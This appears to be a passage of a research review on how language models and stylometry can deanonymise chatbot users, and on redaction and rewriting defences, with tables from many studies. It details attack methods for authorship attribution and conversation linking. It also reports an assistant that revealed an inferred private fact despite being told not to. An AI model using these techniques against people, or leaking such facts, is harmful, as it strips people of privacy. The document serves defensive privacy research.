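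It may be impossible to separate style from topic completely. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats this as an open question and cites Mikros and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-neutral features of style vary with topic. For instance, Marta's messages about shifts probably contain more digits than her messages about her children.

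Researchers can still roughly control for topic. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes earlier work on Reddit that used the conversation or the forum as a stand-in for topic. An equivalent test for SWE-Chat would check whether the attack can link one developer's conversations across two unrelated projects, or tell apart two developers on the same project. If it could do neither, the 50% to 75% result would come almost entirely from recognising projects, though the developers would still lose their anonymity.

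### Word choice in short prompts

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, compared word choice, meaning and style on the same prompts. They used 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users, again identified by hashed IP address. They included only the opening message of each conversation, because people may copy the chatbot's wording later. The median prompt was 98 characters long.

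In each round, about 828 users served as candidates and the other 206 as outsiders. The software learned from 16 prompts per candidate and tried to identify who wrote two other prompts.

| What the software compared | Right user ranked first | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 63.0% | 0.38 |
| Character n-grams | 54.2% | 0.45 |
| Embeddings of meaning | 52.4% | 0.46 |
| Ten measures of style | 24.9% | 0.68 |
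| Words and embeddings together | 64.2% | 0.42 |

The middle column is a closed-set result, where random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The equal error rate, which describes the open-set task, is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts outsiders and wrongly rejects genuine users at the same rate. The word-based method's 0.38 is only moderately better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. When the threshold let in 1% of outsiders, the method recognised 17% of the genuine prompts.

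The software usually picks the right author when the author is known to be on the list of candidates, but it is bad at telling whether the author is on the list. Accuracy also falls as the list grows and rises as the attacker reads more of each user's text. In a separate test, the accuracy of a word-based method fell from 77% with 100 users to 62% with 1,034. With all 1,034 users, it was 39% when the attacker had five prompts per user and 57% with ten.

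Patel and colleagues conclude that people can be identified by their word choice and not by what they ask for. The table doesn't quite support this, because word choice also depends on topic. For example, someone who asks about cornets every week will use the word "cornet" every week.

Repeated prompts may also explain some of the gap between 64% here and 10% in PromptAnonBench. Pham and colleagues checked WildChat conversations with matching openings or endings that came from several users, and found that most were the work of bots. They removed these, and kept at most two such conversations when they all came from one user. Patel and colleagues filtered prompts by language, length and content, then favoured the users with the most prompts, which would tend to select bots and people who reuse a template. Software can easily recognise someone who pastes in the same template twenty times.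 The closed set and the lack of a split by time probably contribute to the gap too.

Patel and colleagues argue that users' styles are highly distinctive but inconsistent, which they call a paradox. They base the claim of distinctiveness on a large gap between the scores of genuine users and those of outsiders. But their measure ignores the direction of the gap, and outsiders tended to resemble some candidate more closely than genuine users resembled their own earlier prompts. As a result, the equal error rate was 0.68, which is worse than chance. With only ten numbers per person and 828 candidates, nearly everyone closely resembles someone else.

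### Style measurements on news articles

News articles are better for studying style, since many journalists cover the same events. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that measures a text before judging who wrote it. It computes figures such as average sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and the share of words that appear only once. GPT-4.1 adds a short description of the style, then compares the results with a candidate's profile.

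In the targeted test, the attacker tries to identify which articles a particular journalist wrote, and that journalist wrote half of the test articles. The F1 score was 0.67 with ten known articles by the journalist and 0.83 with 500. The score fell to 0.36 when the agent had to tell ten journalists apart and also reject articles by other writers.

Comparing embeddings gave an F1 of 0.50 for a single target, regardless of how many articles the attacker had. Zhang and Zhang attribute this to embeddings being better suited to comparing topics. This fits the SWE-Chat results, since embeddings worked well on developers with their own projects but were no use on journalists who cover the same subjects.

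The agent's success is some of the best evidence that style alone can identify people. Its most useful group of measurements, which reached 0.73 on its own, covers the variety and length of words but not which words the author chose. However, these figures depend partly on the type of article. Longer articles contain more different words, for example, and a match report is usually shorter than an investigation.

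The attack was much weaker without a named target. When the agent searched the web for possible authors, its 20 candidates included the right one only 1.2% of the time, and the complete attack identified no author correctly. Zhang and Zhang then gave the agent a database of journalists and their past articles, and its candidates included the right author 78% of the time. Its first guess was now right for 7.8% of articles, and one of its top three was right for 15.6%. When the right author was among the candidates, the first guess was right 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for picking one of the 20 at random.

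The targeted attack stopped improving at around 300 articles per journalist. Few chatbot users have published nearly that much, but a chatbot company may well have 300 conversations from one person.

### Naming the author of a single text

Some people have published so much that a language model can recognise their writing without being given other samples of it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing to compare.

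The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so the models can't have memorised them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% counting only exact name matches. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 49%.

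The researchers also collected 1,258 recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words and asked for each commenter's username. Fable 5.2 got 31% right overall, but its accuracy was much higher for people who had posted more in that forum over the previous year: 2% for those with no posts, 13% for those with up to 50 and 69% for those with more than 500.

In a separate request, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a person's name or username and asked them to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 named the author of under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. On Reddit, its ratings were a better predictor of which users it could identify than the users' posting activity was.

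Because the model works from the text alone, it can name an author only if training has already connected the author's name with certain subjects or writing habits. This normally requires a good deal of signed text. If a person has published nothing, the model may still guess their job or country, but it cannot name them.

The study by Desai and colleagues doesn't show how far the models rely on style. They gave Opus 5.5 limited information about each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time when the model was given five keywords and 53% of the time when it was given the title and abstract, so topic alone was evidently enough for about half of the papers. When the model read the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76%. This increase could come from style, but the full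 text also contains far more technical detail, as well as citations that may include the authors' own work.

An attacker can also use the model's stated confidence to judge which answers to trust. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. This precision would probably also be lower for a collection of ordinary chats.

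None of these texts were chatbot conversations, which are much shorter. The Reddit comments had at least 200 words, while the median WildChat conversation in PromptAnonBench has 45. A model given one of Marta's messages would therefore be very unlikely to name her. A scientist or someone who posts often on Reddit would be easier to identify, even from a chat with no biographical facts.

Obscurity may also protect people less as models improve. When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it had slight knowledge of, and from 0% to 8% on accounts it reported no knowledge of.

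For someone like Marta, the greater risk comes from people who already have her writing. The chatbot company has her old conversations, and her employer has years of her emails. Either could compare an anonymous message with those samples without needing a model trained on data about her.

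## Redaction that tracks a whole conversation

Message-level redaction checks each message alone, so it misses cases like Marta's first three messages, which identify her only when combined. Stream-level redaction masks details in each message based on what the user has disclosed in all the others. For example, it might leave "Lowestoft" in one of Marta's messages if she has said little else, but mask it if she has also mentioned that she is a hospital pharmacist.

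The software's memory can cover one session or a user's whole history. Session memory is easier to build, and the software can delete it when the chat ends. But Marta wrote her three messages on different days, so a tool with session memory would start from nothing each time. A tool with memory of her whole history could connect them, but it would have to keep a lasting record of every identifying detail she had given, and that record would itself be worth stealing.

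Redaction is harder during a live conversation than afterward. A filter between a user and a chatbot has to decide about each message without knowing what comes next, while a custodian preparing stored logs for release can read the whole history before deciding what to mask. Most researchers have worked on the live case.

### Facts that no single session contains

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred from several sessions together but not from any one alone. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and the code they used to book it in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Three models checked every case. All three had to agree that no single session supported the fact, and at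 least two had to recover it from the full history.

The researchers then gave an assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, and told it not to volunteer private information. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, still stated the complete fact in 22.9% of cases when it could see the full history. The rate was between 5.9% and 13.9% when one of six memory systems selected what it saw. An attacker who had the same history and was looking for the fact would probably recover it more often.

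These cases prove that checking sessions separately can fail, but they don't show how often it fails in practice, because Yang and colleagues built every case to have this property. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, looked for a similar effect in office scenarios that weren't designed to produce it. They took pairs of AI agents, neither of which had seen a protected value such as a diagnosis, and checked whether the pair's combined information revealed it. They confirmed no such case among 172,949 pairs.

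Scattered clues therefore seem to reveal a particular secret only when they happen to fit together. Identifying a person is easier in this respect, because almost any few unusual facts are enough.

### How CAMP works

CAMP, which Panjwani proposed in April 2026, is a stream-level redactor with memory for one session. It sits between the user and an outside chatbot and handles each new message as follows:

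1. **Extraction.** Presidio, with extra rules for salaries, account numbers and street addresses, finds the personal details in the message.
2. **Registry.** CAMP adds each detail to a list for the session, along with its type and the message it came from.
3. **Graph.** CAMP draws a network in which each type of detail is a point, and links any two types that have appeared in the same session.
4. **Score.** CAMP calculates a risk score from this network. If the score is below a threshold, it sends the message unchanged.
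5. **Rewriting.** If the score has reached the threshold, CAMP replaces the recorded details with invented ones, both in the new message and in all the earlier ones. "Marta Oliveira" might become "Claire Novak" throughout.
6. **Restoration.** When the chatbot replies to Claire, CAMP changes the name back before Marta sees the answer. The list that pairs real and false details never goes to the chatbot's provider.

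Some details, such as bank account and payment card numbers, never go out whatever the score is. For the rest, the score is a sum over the types of detail seen so far:

score = Σ w(v) × (1 + α × deg(v))

Here w(v) is a fixed weight for type v, deg(v) is the number of other types linked to it, and α sets how much each link adds. Suppose Marta asks for help with a household budget and gives her name, town, employer and salary in four separate messages. The table uses an illustrative α of 0.2, except in the last column, which uses the 0.3 from Panjwani's tests.

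| New detail | Weight | Total weight | Links per type | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Town | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Employer | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| Salary | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.20 | 3.80 |

With a threshold of 2.0, CAMP starts rewriting only at the fourth disclosure if α is 0.2, and at the third if α is 0.3.

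Panjwani introduced the graph to capture the extra danger of certain combinations, such as a town with a salary. But CAMP links every type in the session to every other type, so with n types each has n − 1 links and the formula reduces to

score = total weight × (1 + α × (n − 1)).

The graph therefore adds only a count of types. It can't represent the idea that one pair of details is more revealing than another.

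### Text that the provider already has

In the example with an α of 0.2, Marta's name, town and employer all reach the chatbot's provider before CAMP changes anything. Rewriting the history later does not remove them from the provider's logs. This is a serious problem for CAMP because Panjwani defines the attacker as anyone with access to those logs.

A lower threshold would help only a little. Apart from the numbers that CAMP always blocks, no type of detail has a weight above 0.90, and the lowest threshold Panjwani tried was 1.5. One type can therefore never trigger rewriting by itself, so if a user reveals details one at a time, the first is always sent unchanged.

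The false details may not protect later messages either. Because the assistant resends the whole conversation with each new message, the provider would receive Marta's opening message twice, first with her real name and then with "Claire Novak". Anyone who compared the two versions could tell that Claire was Marta. Her salary would stay hidden, because only a false figure was ever sent, but anything else she wrote under the false name would be linked to her real one.

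CAMP could avoid all this by using false details from the first message onwards. It would then need no threshold or score.

A custodian who redacts stored logs doesn't have this problem, since nothing has been released yet. CAMP's registry might be more useful for these logs, although Panjwani designed and tested it only for live chats.

### Four invented conversations

Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the chatbot and a threshold of 2.0. The table shows how many types of personal detail each tool reportedly exposed to the chatbot.

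| Scenario | Turns | Rewriting began | Exposed with Presidio | Exposed with CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 | Turn 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Hiring | 7 | Turn 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Finance | 8 | Turn 2 | 3 | 0 |
| General | 10 | Turn 5 | 5 | 0 |

The zeros presumably describe the conversation after rewriting, since they can't describe everything the provider received. When Panjwani lowered the threshold to 1.5, CAMP began rewriting the general conversation at turn 3, so the score had reached at least 1.5 by then, which takes at least two types of detail. With the threshold at 2.0, CAMP would have sent those details unchanged and started rewriting only at turn 5.

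The comparison with Presidio is also strange, because CAMP relies on Presidio to find the details. An ordinary tool that masked everything Presidio detected, using the same extra rules, would hide every detail in CAMP's registry and do so sooner. CAMP's real advantage over such a tool is usefulness, since the chatbot receives true details while the score is low, then consistent false ones instead of placeholders.

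Panjwani reports that the chatbot's answers stayed coherent and that none of the false details CAMP substituted were visible to the user. Neither result shows that the answers were correct. Suppose Marta asks about night buses in Lowestoft and CAMP changes the town to Derby. The chatbot would describe the night buses in Derby, CAMP would change "Derby" back to "Lowestoft", and Marta would get Derby's timetable labelled as Lowestoft's.

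The scores are hard to reproduce. Panjwani's published weights give a final score of 8.03 for the five types listed in the healthcare conversation, but the paper reports 6.82.

### What the score leaves out

Panjwani set the weights by hand, and they ignore how rare a detail is. "London" and "Lowestoft" both have a weight of 0.50, though millions more people live in London. A second detail of the same type adds nothing to the score, so someone who names three past employers scores the same as someone who names one, even if only one person in the country has worked for all three.

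CAMP also counts only what Presidio detects. Panjwani acknowledges that it may miss a workplace the user describes but doesn't name. It has no type for hobbies or children, so Marta's cornet and her twins would not raise her score. Keeping track of earlier messages doesn't help with details that were never detected. Detection was also the main weakness of Ogundoyin and Ikram's redactor, which considers who will receive a detail before deciding whether to hide it. Missed detections accounted for 95.5% of the disclosures that still got through.

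Swapping names and places also leaves style and topic almost unchanged. Pham and colleagues linked anonymous conversations, apparently largely by subject matter, and CAMP would do little to prevent this. Hiding a style that recurs across many messages would need a different tool, such as a rewriting method designed for several texts by one author.

### When disclosures happen

Whether a late threshold matters depends partly on when people disclose personal information. If disclosures came slowly and evenly, CAMP would catch most of them. Ogundoyin and Ikram's study provides some evidence on timing from teams of AI agents that share a task. They ran 970 simulations of up to 20 turns each and recorded when an agent first disclosed a protected value. The table covers what they call behavioural channels: final answers, messages between agents, visible reasoning and the files the agents produce.

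| Turns | First-time disclosures | Share of all | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.1% | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 60.5% | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 6.1% | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 22.2% | 7 |

Two-thirds of the disclosures had happened by the end of the third turn. In two of Panjwani's four conversations, CAMP had not started rewriting by then.

However, the table is weak evidence about chatbot users. It records agents passing on information they already held. Each simulation also tracked only one protected value, so the table shows when a secret was first disclosed, not how a profile built up. The researchers scripted the type of each turn, and about 85% of first-time disclosures came when the script had someone ask an agent to confirm something. The early peak may therefore partly reflect where those requests fell in the script.

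In the donated ChatGPT logs that Zaman and Garimella studied, by contrast, the first half of a person's history contained on average 52.2% of the messages flagged for personal information, so people kept disclosing at nearly the same rate throughout. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which covers about 135,000 conversations from another 300 donors, reports personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The share of donors who disclosed something rose from 60–70% early on to over 90% by 2025, and the information they disclosed became more varied. GPT-4o labelled the data and was about 79% accurate when checked against human annotators, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

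Both patterns weaken CAMP's protection. If people disclose early in a conversation, they send the details before the score reaches the threshold. If they disclose steadily over months, most of the risk builds up across sessions, but CAMP resets its score to zero at the start of each session. In any case, a model could often infer gender or country from just the first 5% of a history.

### Limits that apply before anything is sent

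A disclosure budget avoids CAMP's timing problem by checking each detail before release and withholding it if the total disclosed would be too high. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI agents that work on private files. A model in the cloud plans the work using only short descriptions of the files, with labels such as "authentication module". Software on the user's machine controls how much of each description the model receives.

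Each item in a file's description uses a set number of points: 0.5 for the type of file, 2.0 for its role, 1.0 for each label for its contents, and 3.0 for each link to another file. Suppose a file has a budget of 6 points. Its type, role and two content labels use 4.5, so the software would refuse to reveal a link, which would bring the total to 7.5. Sending the same item again uses no more points.

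To show why a limit is needed, Yu and colleagues had an attacker try to match descriptions to the right file among 15 candidates. The attacker succeeded 94.1% of the time with the full description, 78.6% with only the type and role, and 33.5% with only the type. They didn't repeat the attack with the budget switched on, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the budget gives. The type and role use just 2.5 points of the budget, which suggests that it would have to be very tight to stop this attacker. But when the researchers cut the standard budgets to a quarter, the quality of the cloud model's plans fell from 0.80 to 0.51 on a scale up to 1.

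Over a session of 58 synthetic tasks, the budgets for the files in every subject area also ran out. Average plan quality hardly changed, but it fell from 0.75 to 0.52 on coding tasks because the agent kept returning to the same files.

This would be worse in a chat. A person who uses a chatbot every day would eventually use up any fixed budget, and the software would then have to block or blur whatever they said about themselves. Resetting the budget each month would keep the chatbot useful, but the provider would still have everything the person had disclosed in earlier months.

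*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) suggests that the effect of limiting leakage on answer quality depends heavily on the task. It describes a system that answers questions about private material and keeps a running total of what the answers leak, measured in nats, a unit of information. With a limit of 16 nats, the system revealed a planted secret in none of 48 attempts, compared with 46 of 48 without a limit. Two-thirds of the answers in one test needed no more than 16 nats, so the limit hardly affected their quality. But every answer to a set of school maths problems needed more than that, and the limit removed the system's entire benefit.

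### Counting the people who still match

PlanTwin's costs, like CAMP's weights, are fixed numbers that don't depend on how rare a detail is. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many real people match everything sent so far. The system is for hospitals, where a small local model handles each case and can consult stronger outside models. Those models may send follow-up questions, and the local model has to choose what to disclose in reply.

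The researchers measured risk against a register of 205,504 emergency patients. An attacker model extracts facts such as age and symptoms from all the messages about a visit, and the software counts the patients who match. To link visits, it counts only the patients who match all of them. For example, 800 patients might match the facts from one visit and 600 might match those from the next, but only five might match both.

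They trained the local model by rewarding it for correct medical predictions, for withholding personal details and for sharing information that could match many patients. The test used the records of 100 real patients with three to ten visits each, but the consultations were simulated and the researchers invented details such as employers. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model. PAPILLON is an earlier system that rewrites each outgoing message separately.

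| Method | Medical accuracy | Ten or fewer matches, single visit | Ten or fewer matches, visits linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to protect privacy | 0.564 | 48% | 92% |
| PAPILLON | 0.526 | 1% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA | 0.592 | 0% | 0% |

The PAPILLON row is some of the best evidence against judging each message on its own. PAPILLON's messages looked safe in 99% of visits, yet 8% of patients could be narrowed down to ten people or fewer once their visits were linked. With a weaker local model, Granite 4.2 8B, the share of such patients was 91% for PAPILLON and still zero for PrivMeSA. With only 100 patients, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

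However, PrivMeSA's success doesn't show that a long memory is necessary. Its training reward covered one visit at a time, and it keeps no running total of what it sent about a patient on earlier visits. It protected patients across visits by sending very little on each one. In one case it described an 81-year-old woman only as an older adult and declined to give her occupation, which left 22,799 possible patients.

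The training made most of the difference. Without it, the same system left 90% of patients with ten or fewer matches across their visits. When Wang and colleagues trained it with outside models that never asked personal questions, it did not learn to refuse such questions, and the figure was 81%. PAPILLON's local model had no such training, so the two systems in the table differ in training as well as in how they handle messages.

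Counting matches also requires a list of people to count from, and chatbot companies don't have one for cornet players, for example. They could have a model estimate the number instead, as Zheng and colleagues did for single posts, but such estimates are sometimes far off.

None of these teams tested its system on real chat histories, and Panjwani leaves this to future work. Other tools still handle prompts one at a time. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025), for example, introduces a tool that replaces details in a prompt with suitable false ones, and leaves longer conversations to future work. Researchers could use the donated ChatGPT histories for a direct test by redacting each history twice, once with memory and once without, and comparing how many users an attacker could identify and how useful the remaining text was.

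## Paraphrasing and rewriting messages

Redaction tools, with or without a memory, mask or swap particular details and leave the rest of a message as the user typed it. Marta would still write "pls" and sound like herself. In rewriting, a language model restates the message, which can change both how it sounds and what it reveals.

A custodian can rewrite stored logs before sharing them. A user can also have software rewrite each message before it reaches the chatbot, but the rewritten message must still get a useful answer.

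### Four kinds of rewriting

Suppose Marta types this:

> hiya, ive done nights in the pharmacy at a hospital in Lowestoft since my twins were born. can u help me ask my boss for days pls

People use "paraphrasing" for at least four different operations on such a message.

| Operation | Possible result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | Hi, I've worked night shifts in a Lowestoft hospital's pharmacy since I had my twins. Could you help me ask my boss for day shifts? | Exact wording and some habits of style |
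| Change of style | I have worked nights in the pharmacy of a hospital in Lowestoft since the birth of my twins. Please draft a request to my manager for day shifts. | Spelling, tone, punctuation and sentence length |
| Abstraction | hiya, ive done nights at a hospital since my kids were born. can u help me ask my boss for days pls | Facts that few people share |
| False details | hiya, ive done nights in the lab at a hospital in Derby since my son was born. can u help me ask my boss for days pls | The true facts, behind invented ones |

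The first two operations leave every fact in place, so a colleague could still recognise Marta. Software that has her old messages could still match her style after the last two, which don't change it. All four keep the topic, because the chatbot can't help with a request for day shifts without knowing what the request is.

### Hiding a writing style

In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a method that targets only style. A language model reads five texts by an author and describes the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrites each text with instructions to suppress those habits and keep the meaning.

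The test used blog posts by ten authors and Google reviews by nine. The attacker was a classifier trained on the original texts that predicted which author wrote each rewritten text. The table gives its F1 score out of 100.

| Version of the text | Blog posts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 76.8 |
| Earlier paraphrasing method, three settings | 46.8 to 53.1 | 49.3 to 54.9 |
| Plain paraphrase by Llama 3.2 3B | 36.6 | 29.4 |
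| Llama, told to write in a neutral style | 24.1 | 22.6 |
| Llama, given the style profile | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, given the style profile | 49.5 | 47.9 |

Khan and colleagues compare their score of 26.0 on the blog posts with 53.1 for paraphrasing, but the 53.1 comes from an older method at its weakest setting. A fairer comparison is the 36.6 scored by a plain paraphrase from the same Llama model. The profile itself added little protection, since simply asking for a neutral style did slightly better on the blog posts and slightly worse on the reviews.

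The choice of rewriting model made a much bigger difference. MiniCPM stayed closer to the original text and protected the authors far less, so some of Llama's success probably comes from changing more of the content.

An attacker who knows about the tool can also run it on known texts and train on the output. On the reviews, this raised the attacker's F1 from about 21 to 35, which is less than half the score on the original reviews but about three times what guessing among nine people would achieve.

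Zhang and Zhang used the attacking agent to guide the rewriting as well. The agent measures the style of news articles and lists the features that identified the author. It then turns these features into rewriting instructions, such as varying the sentence length or replacing a favourite technical term. Zhang and Zhang compared this guided rewriting with a plain paraphrase.

| Defence | Checking for one known journalist (F1) | Searching for the author (right name in top three) |
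|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.76 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.56 | 1.2% |

Half the articles in the first test were by the targeted journalist, so an attacker who answered "yes" every time would score 0.67. Guided rewriting therefore made the agent useless for this task, while a plain paraphrase left it with a modest advantage. The paraphrase protected authors much better in the second test, probably because identifying an author in a large database requires a closer match than checking one suspected author.

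However, the same agent gave the advice and took the test. A different attacker might notice habits the advice didn't cover. The instructions could also change an article's themes, so the drop may not come from style alone.

### Several texts by one author

Chatbot users write many messages, and small traces of style that survive each rewrite can add up. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier study of Reddit comments that had not been modified. An attacker in that study placed the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment per person and 93% of the time with 16.

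Their own method, AAST, treats everything from one account as a set:

1. A summarising model turns each private text into a more general version.
2. A second model writes several candidate texts from that version.
3. The software discards the half of the candidates whose style is closest to the original.
4. It chooses one of the remaining candidates for each text by looking at the account's texts together.

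For the last step, the software divides the account's texts into two sets and gives each candidate a score:

score = α × similarity to the author's other set − (1 − α) × similarity to the nearest sets by other people

A lower score is better. Suppose α is 0.5 and one candidate would make Marta's set 0.8 similar to her other set and 0.6 similar to her nearest neighbours' sets. Its score is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A second candidate with similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the software would choose the second. The method is meant to make her writing less consistent and more like other people's.

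Ma and colleagues tested AAST on 250 Reddit accounts and 250 bloggers. The attacker took one set of rewritten posts and ranked all 250 accounts by how well their other rewritten sets matched it. With a single Reddit post in each set, the better version of AAST kept the right account out of the attacker's top eight 97% of the time, about what a random ranking would do.

The protection weakened as texts accumulated. With 16 blog posts in each set, the right blogger was in the top eight 61% of the time. Two earlier tools that rewrite each text separately did worse, at 84% and 94%. Choosing the rewrites together seems to help, because when the researchers removed this step, the risk rose and text quality hardly changed.

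AAST picks its rewrites with the same kind of authorship model that the main attacker used, which could make it look more effective than it is. But it also beat the two earlier tools against a separate attacker based on n-grams.

A bigger difference from chatbots is that both sets of text in this test were rewritten, while a chatbot company would compare Marta's rewritten messages with her old originals. The closest test to that situation used 500 journalists' unedited news articles as the known writing and rewritten versions of their tweets as the anonymous text. The attacker's top eight guesses included the right journalist 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

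### Tests where rewriting did much less

Pham and colleagues applied rewriting tools to the chatbot prompts in PromptAnonBench, their test of whether a provider can link anonymous conversations to its registered users. One tool, StyleRemix, pushed every prompt towards formal English in the active voice. Another, a prompt scrubber from a service that sells anonymous access to chatbots, replaces names with consistent placeholders and removes signatures, emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Neither tool meaningfully changed how many users the linking attack detected.

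Part of the reason is that a user counts as detected if the attack links any one of their conversations. Suppose each user has ten conversations and the attack links each one with an independent probability of 10%. It will then detect 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of users. A rewriting tool that halved the probability to 5% would lower the share of users detected only to 40%.

Pham and colleagues also tried a defence of their own, which adds a passage meant to disguise the conversation's topic from the attacker's embedding model. This did more than the other tools to stop an attacker from grouping anonymous conversations by author, but it didn't meaningfully reduce the number of users linked to their accounts. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for the added passage and delete it.

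Desai and colleagues tested rewriting as a defense against models that identify an author from a single text. They asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the content. It rewrote every text twice, and the scores after rewriting are averages over the two versions.

| Texts | Attacker | Authors named before | Authors named after |
|---|---|---|---|
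| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Short stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |
| Stories by very familiar authors | Opus 5.5 | 32 of 34 | 27.5 of 34 |

The large drop for private reviews is some evidence that the models use style, since the rewriting was supposed to keep the content, but those reviews came from only six people. Rewriting hardly made research papers safer, probably because it doesn't change their subject or citations.

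Rewriting was a poor defence for writers the model knows well, as the model still named about four in five of them. The remaining risk is probably higher than the table shows, because Desai and colleagues didn't test the rewritten texts on Claude Fable 5.2, their strongest attacker.

### Why the results differ

These studies tested different attackers, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The classifier that Khan and colleagues used was trained only on original blog posts and reviews. Rewritten text differed from that training data, so the classifier may have failed even where traces of the author remained. Its recovery after retraining supports this explanation. Zhang and Zhang's agent relies largely on measures such as sentence length, which a rewriting model can easily alter. The embeddings in PromptAnonBench mostly reflect what a conversation is about,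 which changes in punctuation don't affect.

A prompt of about 50 words contains little style, so most of what an attacker can use is its topic, which rewriting doesn't change. A long story contains plenty of style, but a faithful rewrite must keep its plot, characters and settings. Rewriting for style should therefore help most with texts of moderate length on subjects that many people write about, such as restaurant reviews and news reports, and it did work best on those.

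Topic probably explains more than length does, and not only in PromptAnonBench. The ten bloggers also had favourite subjects, and Khan and colleagues suspect that their classifier used some of this content as well as style. The Llama rewrites may have made the subjects a little less distinct, which would lower the attacker's score without hiding more of the style.

Good results against an attacker who ignores the defence are weak evidence that a tool works, because a real attacker could train on rewritten text. The tools failed in PromptAnonBench, and mostly failed on familiar story authors, even though nobody had tuned the attack to beat them, which makes these bad results much stronger evidence.

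PromptAnonBench is also the only one of these tests that uses chatbot conversations. A change of style may still protect someone whose anonymous chats are unrelated to their earlier ones. It would do little to protect Marta if she keeps asking about night shifts and brass bands.

### Attacker-guided rewriting

Changing style does nothing about a rare job or an unusual family, so other researchers rewrite the facts. The main difficulty is knowing which facts to change. Robin Staab and colleagues, who had shown that language models can guess personal traits from Reddit comments, proposed using the same ability as a guide in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025). Their method is a loop:

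1. A language model plays the attacker. It reads the text, guesses personal details and points to the clues behind each guess.
2. A model rewrites the passages that contain those clues and tries to leave everything else alone.
3. The attacker reads the new version and guesses again.
4. The loop ends when the attacker has nothing left to guess, or after a set number of rounds.

From Marta's message, the attacker might first guess that she is a pharmacist in Lowestoft. The rewriter would then change "in the pharmacy at a hospital in Lowestoft" to "at a hospital". In the next round, the attacker might notice that "hiya" sounds British, and the rewriter would change it to "hello". No list of personal details would include "hiya", so the loop can find clues that nobody anticipated.

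Other methods vary this idea. According to Wen and Li's summary, IncogniText, by Ahmed Frikha and colleagues, rewrites the text so that the attacker reaches a wrong answer rather than no answer. For example, it might make Marta sound like a student. RUPTA, by Tianyu Yang and colleagues, tries to improve both privacy and usefulness over several rounds. Ma and colleagues found that some versions of RUPTA kept more of the meaning than AAST did, but the texts' writers became much easier to link as the number of texts grew.

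*Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (Yao Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses abstraction, which rephrases what people disclose about themselves in less specific terms. For example, "my twins" might become "my children". This is easier for a user to understand and check, but it depends on first recognising the disclosure.

The loop protects only the details its attacker looks for. This is probably why it did much worse in RAT-Bench when given a standard list of details than when given the exact details to protect.

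Wen and Li also point out that existing evaluations of these methods used attackers without web access. A model that can't search would miss, for example, a conference programme listing Marta's talk about replacing paper prescriptions.

### Rewriting tested against web search

Wen and Li tested several defences against attackers that could search, but they did not test Staab and colleagues' full loop. They used the same 143 invented interviews as in their Presidio test, each of which at least one attacker had already solved. The table shows the average success rate across 12 attackers and the rate for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

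| Defence | Characters changed | Average of 12 attackers | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| NER masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing of learned phrases | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
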